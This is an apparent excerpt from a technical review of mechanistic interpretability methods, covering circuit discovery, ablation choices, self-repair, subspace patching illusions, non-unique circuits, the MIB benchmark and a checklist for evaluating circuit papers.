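Path patching tests whether one component affects the answer through a particular later component. It gives detailed evidence, but only about the routes someone thinks to test. A 12-layer transformer has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, and a signal can pass through or skip each of these 24, so there are about 17 million routes even if all the heads in a layer count as one.

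Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what the parts of a circuit do, as well as where they are. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For example, if an induction head's key depends only on the preceding token, a key that follows the same token in an unrelated text should work just as well. If the model performs worse after the replacements, the hypothesis is incomplete. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the full method often takes too much computation to run because it treats every path through the model separately. Passing the test also does not rule out a different hypothesis that allows the same replacements.

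#### Automated discovery

ACDC, a method for automated circuit discovery, tests a model's connections one at a time. It replaces the signal along each connection with its value on a corrupted prompt and drops the connection if the output barely changes. The result depends on the order of the tests and on how large a change must be for a connection to be kept. In the example with two interchangeable heads, ACDC would drop whichever it tested first and keep the other.

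Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it applies the gradient approximation from attribution patching to every connection at once. If $e$ is the signal along a connection and $m$ is the logit difference, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial e}$$

This estimate can be badly wrong when the response is not linear. Suppose that $m = \min(1, e)$, with $e = 2$ on the clean prompt and $e = 0$ on the corrupted one. The replacement lowers $m$ from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $e = 2$ is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the two prompts. Here the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the correct effect, −1.

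Both versions still score connections individually. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, each can score near zero even though removing both would lose the answer.

#### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph, such as the one Lindsey and colleagues used for the question about Dallas, describes a single prompt. The method replaces the MLP layers with a network whose features are easier to interpret. It then calculates how much each active feature contributes directly to later features and to the output.

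The substitute only approximates the original MLP layers, so some of the computation can be missing from the graph. Large graphs also need pruning to be readable. The method holds attention patterns fixed to keep the contributions linear, so the graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the final position, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". This limitation matters especially for relational reasoning. In tasks that require finding the right box or the right role in an ABA pattern, much of what needs explaining is why heads attend where they do. Interventions on the original model can test individual links in a graph, but they do not show which links are missing.

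### Different replacements give different scores

Miller and colleagues describe six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Unit | Layers, heads, neurons or features |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, one connection, or a full route from input to output |
| Replacement | An activation from another prompt, an average, zeros or noise |
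| Positions | All tokens or chosen ones |
| Direction | Damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one |
| Target | The circuit itself or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared how seven earlier papers measured the faithfulness of circuits, and no two had made the same choices. When they varied these choices for existing circuits, apparently minor changes often led to significantly different faithfulness scores.

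They conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. With the averages that Wang and colleagues used for the sentence about Mary and John, the circuit only has to choose between names. Replacing everything with zeros would also require it to work out that a name is needed. A low score with zeros does not contradict a high score with averages, because the two tests measure performance on different tasks.

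Other testing choices can make a circuit look better than it is. Wang and colleagues specified connections between heads but tested the heads as whole units, which let each head use all of its connections, not just the specified ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns about this problem in tests of this kind.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score at least identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then measured on separate prompts how well it reproduced the model's behaviour, mostly by how often it gave the same answer. They compared circuits found by the same automated method for four tasks in pretrained language models, using activations from other prompts as replacements. The worse circuit had the higher score in 13.2%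 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

Most of these mistakes were minor, since the worse circuit was only about 1 to 2 percentage points behind on average. They were much more serious in a test with modified versions of a known circuit for comparing years. Geng and colleagues got 4.4% of pairs in the wrong order when they used activations from other prompts as replacements, and 53.4% when they used zeros. The average loss in the pairs misordered with zeros was 25.5 points.

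Geng and colleagues suggest that ablation gives the remaining components unusual inputs, and that the score partly measures how well a circuit copes with them. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were consistently ranked in the wrong order and restored some of the replaced signals to their normal values. For 96 pairs, at least one of up to 50 attempts corrected the order, and the same restoration also worked on new prompts. This is good evidence that the unusual inputs contribute to the errors. But they also used ablation to decide which circuit was better, so their standard doesn't directly measure the intact model either.

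### Components that repair the damage

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when an activation from another prompt replaces the layer's output.

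For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though removal can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. To use invented numbers, if a layer adds 2.0 to the logit, but removing it makes another layer add 0.9 more and the MLP layers subtract 0.7 less, the logit falls by only 0.4.

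This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause of self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout might be the cause in GPT-2 small.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) froze some later components at their original values so that they could not compensate. In GPT-2 small, the main name movers scored 0.14 and the backup name movers 0.74 on an ordinary patching test. With freezing, the main name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Freezing is not a general solution, though. In the paper's automated search for circuits, freezing every eligible later head lowered all the measures of circuit quality it used in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B.

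A large effect can also mislead if every task needs the removed head, as may be the case for the first-layer heads in Qwen2.5. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtracted the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. In Qwen3 1.7B, on four of five tasks, removing the circuits found by one version of EAP-IG damaged the target task about as much as removing those found by the best methods. But on three of the five, the removal damaged the other tasks more on average than the target task.

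### Patches that open an unused route

A patch can also change the answer through a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can happen when researchers patch only a subspace of an activation, meaning some of its directions.

A toy activation with two coordinates, $(u, w)$, shows how. It is $(1, 0)$ on prompts about Paris and $(-1, 0)$ on prompts about Rome. No later component uses $u$, but the model would answer "Rome" if $w$ became −1.

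Suppose a researcher patches only the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the Rome run into the Paris run. The activation's component along $v$ changes from $1/\sqrt{2}$ to $-1/\sqrt{2}$, which gives

$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

Now $w$ is −1, and the model answers "Rome". Only $u$ carries information about the city and only $w$ affects the answer, so the result misleadingly suggests that $v$ stores the city. Patching $u$ alone, $w$ alone or the whole activation would not change the answer, so it is a warning sign when patching a subspace has a larger effect than patching the full vector.

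Makelov and colleagues argue that subspace patching needs additional evidence, but they do not reject the method. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the subspaces. The reply disputes how the problem is defined and how common it is, but a changed answer is still not sufficient evidence by itself, as the two-coordinate example shows. Researchers who search for the subspace with the largest effect need to be especially careful, because the search can find directions like $v$.

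### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass every test. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is true. A network could compute it as "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". The two algorithms have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues examined networks trained on tasks such as XOR that were small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different subnetworks computed XOR perfectly, and a single subnetwork could have several valid interpretations. When the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm fitted, and each could fit in several places. Strict causal tests therefore do not always single out one explanation.

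*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also found alternative circuits in pretrained models from three families, so the problem is not limited to toy networks, though they might exaggerate it. It tested every subset of the small groups of neurons that an ordinary analysis would report. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one experiment, replacing neurons with zeros led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing them with activations from other prompts.

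*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the analyst's choices affect which circuit is found for the task about Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of these circuits shared no more than about 4% of their connections. 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to early layers, and 44% mainly to late layers.

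The small overlap partly reflects differences in size. About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 200 shares just 5% with it. Mahale made a fairer comparison between circuits of the same size and found that pairs disagreed about the main group of layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The methods therefore find something real, but two competent analysts could still reach different conclusions.

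*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that changing the input text in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters produced circuits with different connections that were functionally interchangeable. Mahale's circuits did not behave alike, but he also varied the ablation, which changes the task a circuit has to perform. Both results are reasons to trust a description of what a circuit does more than an exact list of its connections, provided researchers have tested the description separately.

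### Benchmarks

Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in *MIB* (2025) to compare methods under the same conditions. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are choosing between two names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

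For the first part, each method provides circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The benchmark plots faithfulness against size and calculates two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 means the circuits match the full model at every size.

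*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark. The table shows some scores for the task with two names.

| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen2.5 0.5B, CPR | Qwen2.5 0.5B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
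| EAP-IG without unstable connections | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

For comparison, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75 in GPT-2 small. The last method repeatedly resampled the training data and discarded connections whose effect changed sign across the samples. For any one set of circuits, CPR can be at most 1 + CMD, so many of the paired scores in the table must come from different circuits. A method can therefore score well on both measures without finding a single set of circuits that scores well on both.

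*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method learns to rank components by training on circuits of many sizes. A CPR this far above 1 means the circuits strongly overshoot the full model. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can make up for poor results at others. A set of circuits with a faithfulness of 2 at half of the sizes and 0 at the rest would have a CPR of 1, the same as a set that matched the model perfectly at every size.

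Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own circuits with those released by Arora and colleagues on 12 combinations of model and task. The average CMD was about 0.92 for Arora and colleagues' circuits and 0.24 for Vaidyanathan and colleagues'. Arora and colleagues' circuits had the higher CPR and recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes. Arad and colleagues suggest that CPR is more useful for finding components that help a model do a task well, and CMD for explaining what the model does. By that standard, ranking first on the leaderboard is weak evidence that a circuit explains the model better.

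The benchmark also does not test whether a description of what a circuit's components do is correct. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for this, using models with known circuits so that descriptions can be compared with a correct answer.

### A checklist for reading a circuit paper

These questions apply to most new circuit papers:

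1. **What is the claim?** Look for the model, the type of prompt, the unit of analysis and the wrong answer used in the logit difference. A list of important heads is a weaker claim than an account of what each head does.
2. **What replaced the missing activations?** The result is stronger if it holds for several kinds of replacement. Be cautious if it relies only on zeros.
3. **What lies behind the faithfulness score?** Check the logit differences for the full model, the circuit and the corrupted run. Look for scores above 1 and for large differences between prompts.
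4. **Does removing the circuit damage the behaviour?** It should do more harm than removing random components of the same number and type, and much less harm to unrelated tasks.
5. **Did the researchers look for backups?** They could remove components together, freeze later ones, or compare direct and total effects.
6. **If they patched a subspace, does the model normally use it?** Compare the effect with that of patching the whole activation.
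7. **Could the description of each component have failed a test?** Exchanging binding IDs and writing an induction circuit by hand are good examples, because a wrong description would probably have given a different result.
8. **Does the same circuit appear again?** Look for repeated searches with other samples of prompts, thresholds and discovery methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a test of this kind.
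9. **Does the circuit work on new prompts?** Rewording a prompt should leave its score about the same. Prompts designed to break the proposed mechanism, such as sentences that repeat both names, are a harder test.
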